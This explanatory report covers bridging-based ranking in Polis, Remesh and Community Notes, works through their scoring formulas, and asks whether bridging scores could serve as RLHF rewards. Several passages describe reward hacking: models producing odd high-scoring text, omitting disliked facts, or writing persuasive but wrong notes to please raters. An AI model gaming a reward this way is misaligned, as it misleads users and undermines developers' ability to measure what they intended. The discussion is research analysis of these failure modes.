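# Bridging-Based Ranking as a Training Signal for Language Models

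## What it means to reward agreement across opposing groups

Bridging-based ranking orders posts, comments or proposals by how much support they get from people who usually disagree with each other. It puts first whatever has support on more than one side of a dispute, even when something else has more support in total and would come first in a plain popularity count. The consultation software Polis and the Community Notes feature on X (formerly Twitter) both apply this principle to text that people have already written. Researchers have since proposed using the same kind of score to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write text that opposing groups would both endorse.

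### Training on people's preferences

A language model is first trained on a very large body of writing to predict which words come next. That alone does not make it a useful assistant. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a strong model at this stage completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with the right name, then continues into gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore train the model further to change how it answers, which is called fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is fine-tuning based on people's preferences. It suits tasks where nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is, but most people can say which of two answers they like better.

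The classic recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first helped to build a set of about 13,000 prompts with good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the older model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, on a set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, this answer over that one, and on those pairs the researchers trained a reward model: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The numbers have to fit the contractors' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

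P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

The last step needs no new human judgements. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The weak point is that the reward model only approximates what people want, and it does so from a limited set of answers. A language model under this pressure can end up producing odd text that happens to score well. The usual name for this is reward hacking: scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted to measure. To hold it back, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Leaving aside an extra term that preserves general language ability, training maximises

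r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model before this step, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An answer that has become a hundred times more probable than at the start has about 4.6β subtracted from its reward. When β is near zero, only the reward counts, and raising it limits how far the model can change until it hardly changes at all. The method worked well by its own measure, since contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time.

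Developers now use RLHF alongside newer methods. Lambert describes it as one component of a longer process that also includes training on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also covers rubric-based rewards, for which another model grades each answer against written criteria. Human preferences are still used, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes fine-tuning toward the values in a written constitution, and it also lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. In all of these methods, the training algorithm needs a number for each answer, but it works the same way wherever the number comes from. A bridging score could therefore replace the usual reward without any change to the rest of the training process.

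### What a single reward hides

The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so for most answers the data could not show whether the contractors agreed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning to the average preference "may not be desirable" where labellers disagree, and that one of the biggest open questions was how to design a process that reaches broad consensus among many groups.

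*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem using the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they find more helpful. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give text about the grant low scores, and the chatbot mentions it less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who depend on such aid.

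Suppose that 80% of users are well-off students, 20% are poorer students, and there are three possible answers: one that leaves the grant out, one that is mostly about the grant, and one that covers the usual ground and adds a short paragraph on the grant. Well-off students prefer the answer without the grant, then the one with the short paragraph, then the one mostly about the grant. Poorer students have the opposite order. Across all comparisons, the answer without the grant beats its rivals 80% of the time, the one with the short paragraph 50%, and the one mostly about the grant 20%. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly, ordinary preference learning on pooled comparisons produces a reward model that ranks answers by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The top reward therefore goes to the answer that a fifth of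 users like least, and the reward doesn't show that the groups disagree or how much each has at stake. The answer with the short paragraph is nobody's last choice, and if both groups would call it acceptable when asked separately, a score built on agreement between them would rank it first.

Some evidence suggests that real systems have this fault. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics and found that they matched those of several demographic groups poorly. Prompting the models to take a given group's side did not fully fix the mismatch. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, separated the kinds of preference while learning the reward. This raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups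 from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Because the setting was controlled and noise-free, the result shows that pooling can cause harm by itself, but we can infer little from it about how large the harm is in a commercial chatbot.

One way to handle disagreement is to stop looking for a common answer. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that averaging and majority voting both suppress minority views. The other way is to keep one model and combine people's judgements differently. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) discuss an existing method that learns a reward for each group and then trains the model for whichever group has the lowest reward. They found that this method performs poorly when that group is a minority, and that learning what the groups' judgements have in common raised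 win rates by up to 20%. Bridging is also a way of combining judgements in one model, although it grew out of a dispute over social media feeds.

### Bridging-based ranking

The term comes from *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center that criticises engagement-based ranking, the practice of ordering content by how likely a user is to click on it, comment on it or keep watching. Ovadya argues that divisive and sensational material attracts attention, and that ranking by engagement brings it even more, which gives anyone who wants money, status or power, including politicians and journalists, a reason to produce it. The earlier steps of this argument are better supported than the conclusion. Ovadya cites studies in which attacks on an opposing group raised engagement, but also acknowledges that academics disagree about how much recommendation systems add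 to division. Ovadya also argues that showing the newest posts first would not solve the problem, because it favours whoever posts the most.

Bridging-based ranking was proposed as a replacement for engagement-based ranking. Given two articles on immigration, an engagement-based feed would favour the one that keeps people scrolling and arguing, while a bridging-based feed would favour the one that helps opposing sides understand each other. In a toy example with a green and a blue party, the bridging-based feed puts the one post that members of both parties liked at the top, even when the reader is green and the author is blue. Bridging-based ranking differs from showing people more of what the other side writes, which Ovadya notes can make polarisation worse.

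In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) extended the idea from feeds to anything that directs people's attention, including online consultations and citizens' assemblies with human facilitators. They defined the goal as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, with room left for productive conflict. No algorithm can measure that directly, so a bridging score, the number that a bridging algorithm gives an item, usually measures what they call diverse approval, which is support for the item from people who would normally disagree. An item can have diverse approval without serving the goal. *Bridging Systems* gives the example of people on the left and right sharing a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, which bridges the political divide but harms a group that is on neither side of it. Similarly, in the college example, a score based on agreement between Democrats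 and Republicans would do nothing for low-income students unless the two parties happened to differ over the grant.

Polis is open-source software for consulting large groups. Participants write short statements on a topic and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but they cannot reply to one another. The software uses the votes to sort participants into two to five opinion groups. It then shows how each group voted on each statement and highlights the statements that have support in every group. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, for consultations on digital policy. Public bodies in the United States, Canada, Singapore, Finland and elsewhere have also used it, and in 2025 the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to gather residents' ideas for a 25-year plan. The United Nations has used Remesh, a commercial tool with a similar purpose, in Libya.

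Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot named Birdwatch, with 1,000 contributors. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note with context and a source, and other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows the note to all users only if it reaches the status Currently Rated Helpful, which requires favourable ratings from people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings. A simple majority is not enough, and most notes never reach that status. By late 2023 the programme had about 133,000 contributors in more than 50 countries. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, report that Meta had since brought in notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, that YouTube was testing them and that TikTok was introducing its own version, Footnotes.

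### From choosing text to producing it

Polis and Community Notes select from statements and notes that people write for their own reasons, using a score to decide which ones others see. If the score misses something important, such as whether a note is true, the damage is limited because the algorithm can only promote what somebody thought worth writing.

A reward changes what a model writes, because training repeatedly makes higher-scoring answers more probable. Qualities that the score doesn't measure can be lost in the process. Suppose that notes score slightly better when they omit a figure that one side dislikes. A ranking algorithm would sometimes pick such a note over a fuller one, but fine-tuning on the same score could teach a model to omit such figures routinely.

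The difference is partly one of degree, since ranking also changes what people write. Ovadya thought this effect might matter more than the effect on what people read, and gave the example of YouTube, which encouraged longer videos when it changed its main measure of success from views to watch time in 2012. But human authors adapt slowly, and their convictions and reputations weaken the incentive. In fine-tuning, the main restraint is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is the same for a change that improves an answer as for an equally large one that spoils it.

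Ovadya and Thorburn already listed machine learning among the uses of a bridging signal, alongside ranking and testing design changes, though the learner in their example was a recommender system. They also warned about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. For example, a platform could raise diverse approval by promoting puppy videos, with no effect on political debate. Li and colleagues propose to train note-writing models on a predicted Community Notes score, but as a safeguard, human contributors would still rate every note before X displayed it. A general-purpose chatbot lacks this safeguard because its answers go straight to the person who asked, and people on the other side of the argument may never see them.

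Whether a bridging score can serve as a reward therefore depends on several conditions that could partly be taken for granted when the score was used only for selection. A newly generated answer has no votes, so a model has to predict how opposing groups would rate it, and the predictions have to stay accurate as training pushes answers toward the model's errors. The score also has to resist manipulation. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that even ordinary RLHF can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences, and with a bridging score they could also pose as members of the other camp. Finally, agreement has to track accuracy. Li and colleagues worry that a model trained for high ratings could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong but cite convincing sources. They also expect a pull toward an "optimally inoffensive" style. If saying less is the surest way to please both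 sides, the reward may make answers less informative on the questions where people most need a full one.

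## How Polis and Remesh score agreement between groups

To score support across a divide, an algorithm needs a list of groups and a rule for combining their approval rates. Polis groups participants by how they vote, then multiplies the groups' approval rates. Remesh uses groups the organisers name in advance, such as age bands or nationalities, and takes the lowest approval rate among them. The two formulas can rank the same statements differently, and the choice of groups can matter as much as the formula.

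### How Polis finds groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), written by the software's developers, starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An "agree" vote counts as +1, a "disagree" vote as −1 and a "pass" as 0. Most of the table is usually empty, because a conversation can collect hundreds of statements and few people vote on all of them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined the voting records of 119 Polis conversations. In those that kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on about 15% of the statements available, in a first session of under four minutes.

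The votes that do exist are not a random sample. Polis decides which statement each person sees next, and it gives extra weight to statements that are new, that few people pass on, that help to tell participants apart, or that have already drawn agreement. After ten votes, a statement that everyone agreed with has 121 times the weight of one that everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. (Gelauff also found that a bug had switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

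Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that the statement did receive, and leaves out participants who cast fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the votes vary most. These become the axes of a flat map on which each participant is a point, with people who vote alike close together. The filled-in averages pull people who cast few votes toward the centre. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that the person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

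An algorithm called k-means then divides the map into K clusters, assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre. Polis tries every K from 2 to 5 and picks the one with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other cluster. A new K has to score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, so that the number of groups on screen doesn't change too often. *Opinion Groups*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges that there is no single right way to find opinion groups. It describes k-means as an old and simple method that can find only limited kinds of pattern but gives results that are fairly predictable and easy to interpret.

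### Group-aware consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates the approval rate of statement s in each group g:

P(g, s) = (1 + "agree" votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

Group-aware consensus, the Polis bridging score, is the product of these rates:

GAC(s) = P(1, s) × P(2, s) × … × P(K, s)

Only real votes enter this formula, so the filled-in averages affect the score only through how voters are grouped. The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate close to one half when a group has cast few votes. If 31 of 38 voters in one group and 5 of 8 in the other agree with a statement, the smoothed rates are 32/40 = 0.8 and 6/10 = 0.6, and the score is their product, 0.48. If nobody in the second group had voted on the statement, that group's rate would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.40.

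The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the formula is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority, since even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low. With three groups, approval rates of 95%, 95% and 10% give a score of only 0.09, while 75% in every group gives 0.42. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows, so a statement with 80% approval in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. This doesn't affect the ranking within one conversation, because every statement is scored across the same groups, but it makes scores from different conversations hard to compare. A developer training one model on many topics would have to correct for this, for example by taking the K-th root of the product for K groups.

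### Max-min bridging

On Remesh, participants answer demographic questions as they join. They then write answers to open questions and vote on a sample of one another's answers. The bridging score is the approval rate in the group that approves least:

b(s) = min{a(1, s), a(2, s), …, a(N, s)}

Here a(g, s) is the share of group g that agrees with statement s. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) developed guidelines for AI assistants with members of the US public, grouped by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. Their guidelines on medical advice had 75% support overall and 70% in the least supportive groups, so the max-min score was 70%.

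In 2024, a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used the same formula. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers defined three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. A two-sided scheme might have marginalised the third group. The organisers expected unequal turnout, and the formula gives larger groups no extra influence. About 120 people took part in the joint stage, which produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group. All the participants worked in civil society peacebuilding, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider populations would accept.

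Remesh also handles missing votes differently. It combines a language model with a statistical model of voting patterns to predict each missing vote, then calculates the group rates from the completed table. Max-min scores therefore depend partly on predicted votes, which any reward for newly written text would also need.

The minimum is sensitive to errors in those predictions. If the organisers divide people by traits such as age, gender and religiosity, a single subgroup estimate that is too low can exclude a statement that does bridge the main divide. Konya and colleagues therefore drew up a second list of candidate statements with the Community Notes algorithm, which infers people's viewpoints from their votes. At the end, they also asked all participants to vote on every final statement, so the published approval rates involved no predictions.

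### What each formula counts as agreement

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares the formulas using a population of 100 voters, split into a group of 70 and a group of 30. A statement has 60 approvers, and the question is how those approvers should be divided between the groups for the statement to count as most bridging. The last two rows of the table show the paper's cases, and the first row shows a lopsided split added for this report.

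| Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Approval rates | Minimum (Remesh) | Product (Polis) | Pairs of approvers from different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.71 and 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 500 |
| 42 | 18 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 756 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.43 and 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 900 |

The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, which Blair and colleagues call proportionality. The product is highest when both groups have the same number of approvers, because that creates the most pairs with one approver from each group. Blair and colleagues call this connectivity.

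The two ideas conflict in the last row, where the statement has a higher product than one with 60% support in both groups, even though 40 of the 70 people in the larger group do not approve of it. This order is wrong if agreement means that most people in each group say yes, but right if it means that as many people as possible share a view with someone from the other group.

The conflict may seldom matter for statements that people have already written. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored statements from Polis conversations by the lower of two groups' approval rates and reports that this score closely tracked the product of the two rates. But the match may not hold after training, which pushes a model toward whatever raises the score.

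Suppose a model's answers have approval rates of 0.80 and 0.50 in two groups, and a change in style would move them to 0.52 and 0.51. Training on the minimum would favour the change, because the minimum rises from 0.50 to 0.51 even though the first group's approval falls sharply. Training on the product would discourage it, because the product falls from 0.40 to 0.27. However, the product rewards gaining an approver in a small group more than in a large one. If approval starts at 60% in both of Blair and colleagues' groups, one more approver in the group of 30 raises the product more than twice as much as one more in the group of 70.

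### Scoring across many divisions

Blair and colleagues' main criticism applies to both platforms. Each uses a single division of the participants, so a statement that bridges that division can score well even if it splits people along another, such as the one between richer and poorer students in the college example. Adding demographic groups helps only if someone thinks to include the relevant ones.

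Their alternative uses every statement in the conversation as a possible dividing line. Each statement y splits the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. To score a statement x, the algorithm measures how well x bridges each of these splits and takes the average over all m statements:

B(x) = (1/m) · Σ_y b(a₁, a₂; w)

Here w is the share of participants who approve of y, a₁ is x's approval rate among those participants, a₂ is x's approval rate among everyone else, and b is a formula that scores a single split.

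Blair and colleagues proved that scores of this form are the only ones that meet three conditions. The score must not depend on who the individual voters are. Copying every voter the same number of times must leave the score unchanged. And when two sets of statements that the same people voted on are merged, the new score must be the average of the two old ones, weighted by the number of statements in each. The last condition is the most debatable because it gives every statement equal weight as a way of dividing voters, so twenty rewordings of one complaint count twenty times. Blair and colleagues suggest that human moderators or a language model could give less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements.

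They propose two ways of scoring a split. **Pairwise disagreement** follows the connectivity idea:

b(a₁, a₂; w) = 4 · w(1 − w) · a₁ · a₂

This is the Polis product for two groups, adjusted for their sizes. The adjustment matters because the average covers splits of very different sizes. With 30 approvers in each group, the unadjusted product is 0.43 for groups of 70 and 30 but 0.36 for two groups of 50, although the only difference is how the people who disapprove are divided between the groups. Pairwise disagreement is 0.36 in both cases.

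Up to a constant factor, it is the only formula that meets three conditions. For any two fixed groups, it ranks statements in the same order as the Polis product. The score does not depend on how the disapprovers are spread, and it falls to a quarter of its value when two groups have equal approval rates and both rates halve. A second proof, which does not refer to Polis, replaces the first condition with two others: support from one side alone scores zero, and moving an approver to the side with fewer approvers raises the score in proportion to the gap between the sides.

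The name comes from another way of calculating the score. Apart from a constant factor, the score equals the square of the share of participants who approve of x, multiplied by the average disagreement between two of those approvers. Their disagreement is the fraction of statements on which their votes differ.

The **p-mean** follows the proportionality idea:

b(a₁, a₂; w) = (w · a₁^p + (1 − w) · a₂^p)^(1/p)

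The number p, which can be at most 1, controls how much a low approval rate in one group lowers the score. At p = 1 the score is the overall approval rate, and as p falls toward minus infinity the score approaches the minimum that Remesh uses. In the example above, the statement with 30 approvers in each group scores 0.60 at p = 1, 0.52 at p = −1 and 0.43 at the minimum, while the statement with equal rates scores 0.60 in all three cases.

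This family also follows from three conditions. The score must come from applying the same transformation to each group's rate and adding the results, weighted by group size. Halving both rates must halve the score. For a fixed number of approvers, equal rates must score highest. Konya and colleagues had proposed a similar adjustable formula for Remesh in 2023, after noting that the minimum ignores group sizes and depends entirely on the group with the lowest rate.

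Averaging over many splits can't distinguish a population with two hostile camps from one with many scattered opinions, because it uses only one dividing statement at a time. That difference is important if the purpose of bridging is to reduce hostility between camps.

### Tests on elections and consultations

Blair and colleagues compared the scores on complete data using approval ballots collected during two French presidential elections, on which people could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The 2002 data cover 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. In these tests, they set p to minus infinity, so the p-mean was the minimum averaged over all splits.

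In the 2007 data, 47% of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean both ranked him first, but the Polis score ranked him 11th out of 12. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, although her approvers were fewer (43%) and less varied. Blair and colleagues attribute Bayrou's low rank to the clusters that the algorithm found. The Polis score multiplies across groups, so one unfavourable group is enough to make it low, and with just 12 candidates, the votes on any one of them can strongly influence where the group boundaries fall. A single statement should have less influence in a Polis conversation with hundreds of them, so errors this large may be less common there.

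In the 2002 data, the Polis score and the p-mean both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, while pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, who had more approvers, though they were less varied. The rankings were mostly similar on three smaller sets of ballots, from a poster competition in two groups and a choice of university tutorials.

These comparisons are also biased toward pairwise disagreement. Blair and colleagues judge a candidate by the number of approvers and by how much those approvers disagree. Pairwise disagreement is calculated from exactly these two quantities, so with complete data its top-ranked candidate can never be worse on both than another candidate. The election results show that the scores differ, but they aren't independent evidence of which score finds the common ground that people would recognise.

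The Seattle data have the same gap. They come from a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters, 54 statements and 15.7% of the possible votes. Each formula chose a different winner:

- The p-mean put first a statement that no business should be able to pay less than a livable wage, which 63% of voters approved of.
- The Polis score put first a worry that customers would face higher prices and spend less, with 59% approval.
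- Pairwise disagreement put first a statement that the policy was a good if imperfect start on income inequality, with 72% approval.

Blair and colleagues think the statement selected by the p-mean is arguably the most bridging, judging by how its approvers are spread. For training, it matters more that the same votes can favour a firm demand, a worry about costs or qualified support, depending on the formula.

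### What happens when votes are missing

Blair and colleagues then deleted votes from the French data and checked how well each score recovered its original ranking. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. When they deleted votes at random, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean stayed close to their original rankings, but the Polis score did noticeably worse once fewer than half of the votes remained. It did worse still when they simulated the way Polis chooses which statements to show. When few votes remained in that simulation, its τ was negative in both elections, so the new ranking tended to reverse the original.

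Real conversations fall in this range. In the Polis datasets of PrefLib, a public library of voting data, participants cast a median of 15.5% of possible votes. The new scores also have a theoretical guarantee for missing votes, but it is too weak to be useful in practice. For a conversation with as many statements as Seattle's, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require nearly two billion participants if the rarest statements reached 15% of them. The case for the new scores therefore rests on the simulations, where their advantage over the Polis score was smaller on the smaller sets of ballots.

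There is also direct evidence that Polis scores depend on how the groups are drawn. Blair and colleagues recalculated the scores of 371 statements from the Bowling Green consultation. With Polis's own groups, they reproduced the official scores exactly. When they applied their own version of the clustering to the same votes, τ fell to 0.77, and one statement's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

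The difference arises because Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, while Blair and colleagues clustered all of the votes at once. Gelauff found the same problem on a larger scale. He could not reproduce the reported groups because the exported data don't include the intermediate steps. When he clustered the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. He claims only that the new groups are different, not that they are better. Polis also never chooses fewer than two groups, so it divides even a population with no clear camps.

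The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges this dependence on its page about the score and concludes that the choice of clustering method needs careful thought. Grossi (2026) notes in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that there is almost no research on which algorithms such platforms should use, even though the platforms' quality depends on them.

### An unstable score as a reward

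In a consultation, people can inspect the groups, read the top statements and run the analysis again. A reward model learns from the scores without these checks. If developers turned the Bowling Green scores into pairs of better and worse statements, a τ of 0.77 would mean that redrawing the groups reversed about one pair in nine. The InstructGPT contractors also disagreed with one another often, but individual raters' errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, while a misplaced group boundary affects every statement that the misplaced people voted on. The reward model could learn that error as if it were a real preference, and training would then push the language model toward it. With a negative τ, as in the simulations with few votes, training would on average favour the less bridging answers.

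Taking the lowest approval rate among fixed groups avoids the clustering problem but amplifies noise. Suppose the true approval rate for an answer is 70% in each of five groups, and about 20 people vote in each. Chance will typically move each measured rate by about 10 percentage points, and the lowest of the five will average about 58%. The reward would then depend largely on which group happened to come out low.

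Pairwise disagreement and the p-mean seem better suited to training because averaging over many splits reduces both problems. The two measures still need votes on other statements about the same topic, since those statements define the splits. For a question that no consultation has covered, a developer would have to choose the statements, and that choice would determine which disagreements the reward takes into account.

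## How Community Notes scores agreement between raters

Community Notes gives each rater a position on a line, inferred from their past ratings, whereas Polis and Remesh divide people into groups. The algorithm then estimates how helpful a note is after allowing for its raters' positions. This estimate, called the note intercept, largely determines whether X shows the note. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) set out the original method while the programme was still a Twitter pilot. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

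### A rating in four parts

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as a sum of four terms:

r̂(u, n) = μ + h(u) + i(n) + f(u) · g(n)

The first term, μ, is a global average of how favourable ratings are. The rater intercept h(u) measures leniency, since some people call most notes helpful and others very few. The note intercept i(n) measures how favourably raters in general rate the note. The last term multiplies the rater factor f(u), the rater's position on the line, by a matching note factor g(n). The product is positive when the two factors have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

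Suppose that μ is 0.5, a rater's leniency is 0.1 and a note's intercept is 0.2. If the rater's factor is 0.8 and the note's is −0.25, their product is −0.2 and the predicted rating is 0.6. For an equally lenient rater on the other side, with a factor of −0.8, the predicted rating is 1.0. The note's intercept adds the same 0.2 to both predictions, so it captures the part of the note's reception that does not depend on the rater's side.

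The algorithm has only the ratings to start from. It finds all the other numbers together, by minimising

Σ (r − r̂)² + λᵢ · (μ² + Σ h² + Σ i²) + λ_f · (Σ f² + Σ g²)

The first sum adds up the squared prediction errors for the ratings people actually gave. The other terms are penalties that keep every number near zero unless the ratings support moving it. The penalties are necessary because most of the table is empty. In the pilot data, the median note had 4 ratings and the median rater had given 8.

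Recommender systems commonly use this technique, matrix factorization, to predict what a particular person will like. Community Notes instead uses it to estimate and remove the personal part of each rating, which gives each note one score for everybody.

### Why one-sided approval mostly stays out of the score

Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on intercepts, λᵢ, at 0.15 and the penalty on factors, λ_f, at 0.03. They penalized intercepts more so that the model would explain as much of the ratings as possible through viewpoints before attributing any to a note's general helpfulness, because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

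The effect is easiest to see when only one side has rated a note. Suppose two raters with a factor of 1 both call the note helpful and nobody else rates it. With μ at 0.5 and no difference in leniency, their ratings are 0.5 above average. A note intercept of 0.5 would explain this, and so would a note factor of 0.5, which would mean that the note appeals to their side. Both explanations fit the ratings equally well, so the result depends on the penalties. With the 2022 weights and the raters' values held fixed, the note gets a factor of 0.41 and an intercept of only 0.08. With equal penalties, each would be about 0.25.

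More generally, if all the raters of a note have the same factor f, the share of their approval that goes into the intercept is

1 / (1 + 5f²)

where 5 is the ratio of the two penalties. The share is a sixth for f = 1, 44% for f = 0.5, and everything for f = 0. Approval from people in the middle of the line therefore counts much more than one-sided approval from people near the ends. The middle is also where newcomers start. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the penalty keeps a new rater's factor near zero until there are enough ratings to move it, so the model treats someone it knows little about as a neutral judge. They call this both a strength and a vulnerability, since an attacker would like to look neutral too.

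Once both sides have voted, the ratings alone can be used to separate general helpfulness from partisan appeal. In this example, raters A and B have a factor of 1, raters C and D have a factor of −1, and everything else is as before. The table compares two pairs of notes, and both notes in a pair have the same average rating.

| Note | A | B | C | D | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
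|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan, everyone votes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Moderate, everyone votes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Partisan, D does not vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Liked by both sides, D does not vote | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | – | 0.67 | −0.24 | 0.24 |

When everyone votes, the partisan note and the moderate note get the same score. The partisan note's factor of 0.50 shows that it divides people, but the model doesn't lower the note's intercept for that. The intercept reflects only that the note's reception was average across the two sides combined.

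The difference between a plain average and the note intercept appears when one side casts more votes. Without D's vote, the partisan note's average rises to 0.67, but its intercept stays at zero because the model attributes the rise to the larger share of voters from the side that likes it. The last note has the same average but a clearly higher intercept, because even the side that likes it less gave it 0.5. A plain average would let the larger or more active side decide which notes appear, and the intercept corrects for that.

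### Where the demand for agreement comes from

If two camps are at equal distances from zero and we ignore the small effect of the penalties, the note intercept is the midpoint between the camps' average ratings, minus μ. It can therefore rise when the scores used by Polis and Remesh fall. Suppose a note's average ratings are 0.80 in one camp and 0.50 in the other, and a change of wording would move them to 1.00 and 0.35. The lower average would fall from 0.50 to 0.35 and the product from 0.40 to 0.35, so the note would score lower under both max-min bridging and group-aware consensus. The midpoint would rise from 0.65 to 0.675, and the note intercept would rise with it.

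In Community Notes, much of the demand for agreement comes from requiring a note to have an intercept of at least 0.40. If μ were 0.5, the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings would have to be at least 0.90. Neither average can exceed 1, so neither could be below 0.80. The actual requirement depends on the fitted value of μ and on the raters' positions. If one camp were at 1 and the other at −0.5, the camp nearer the centre would have twice the weight of the other.

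Combining a score with a high threshold works well for selecting notes. In training, however, using the raw intercept as the reward would also reward every gain below that threshold, which a model could achieve by pleasing one camp more than it annoyed the other.

### From ratings to a status

The main version of the algorithm fits the model twice. It first excludes raters with fewer than 10 ratings and notes with fewer than 5, then fits the model and gives each remaining note a provisional status. It then drops raters whose ratings match those statuses poorly and fits the model again on the remaining ratings.

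The rules for dropping raters appear in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the official guide. A rater's score is

(s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of highly abusive notes the person rated helpful. A rating is valid if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before they could have known the outcome, and if the note ended up with a Helpful or Not Helpful status. A person's ratings are included in the second fit only if their score is at least 0.66. Someone who matched the outcome on 36 of 40 valid ratings scores 0.90, but rating one highly abusive note helpful would reduce that to 0.65 and exclude all of their ratings. People who write notes must also have a good record as authors. In 2022, these filters removed about half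 of the raters and half of the ratings.

The filter is meant to remove careless and hostile raters, but it can also remove people who sincerely and persistently disagree with the outcome. The final score then measures agreement among raters who mostly agreed with the results of the first fit. A model trained to predict that score would learn the preferences of this smaller group rather than those of everyone who rates notes.

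The second fit leads to one of three statuses. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the current core thresholds:

- Currently Rated Helpful: an intercept of at least 0.40.
- Currently Rated Not Helpful: an intercept below −0.05. In 2022 the threshold was −0.08.
- Needs More Ratings: everything in between.

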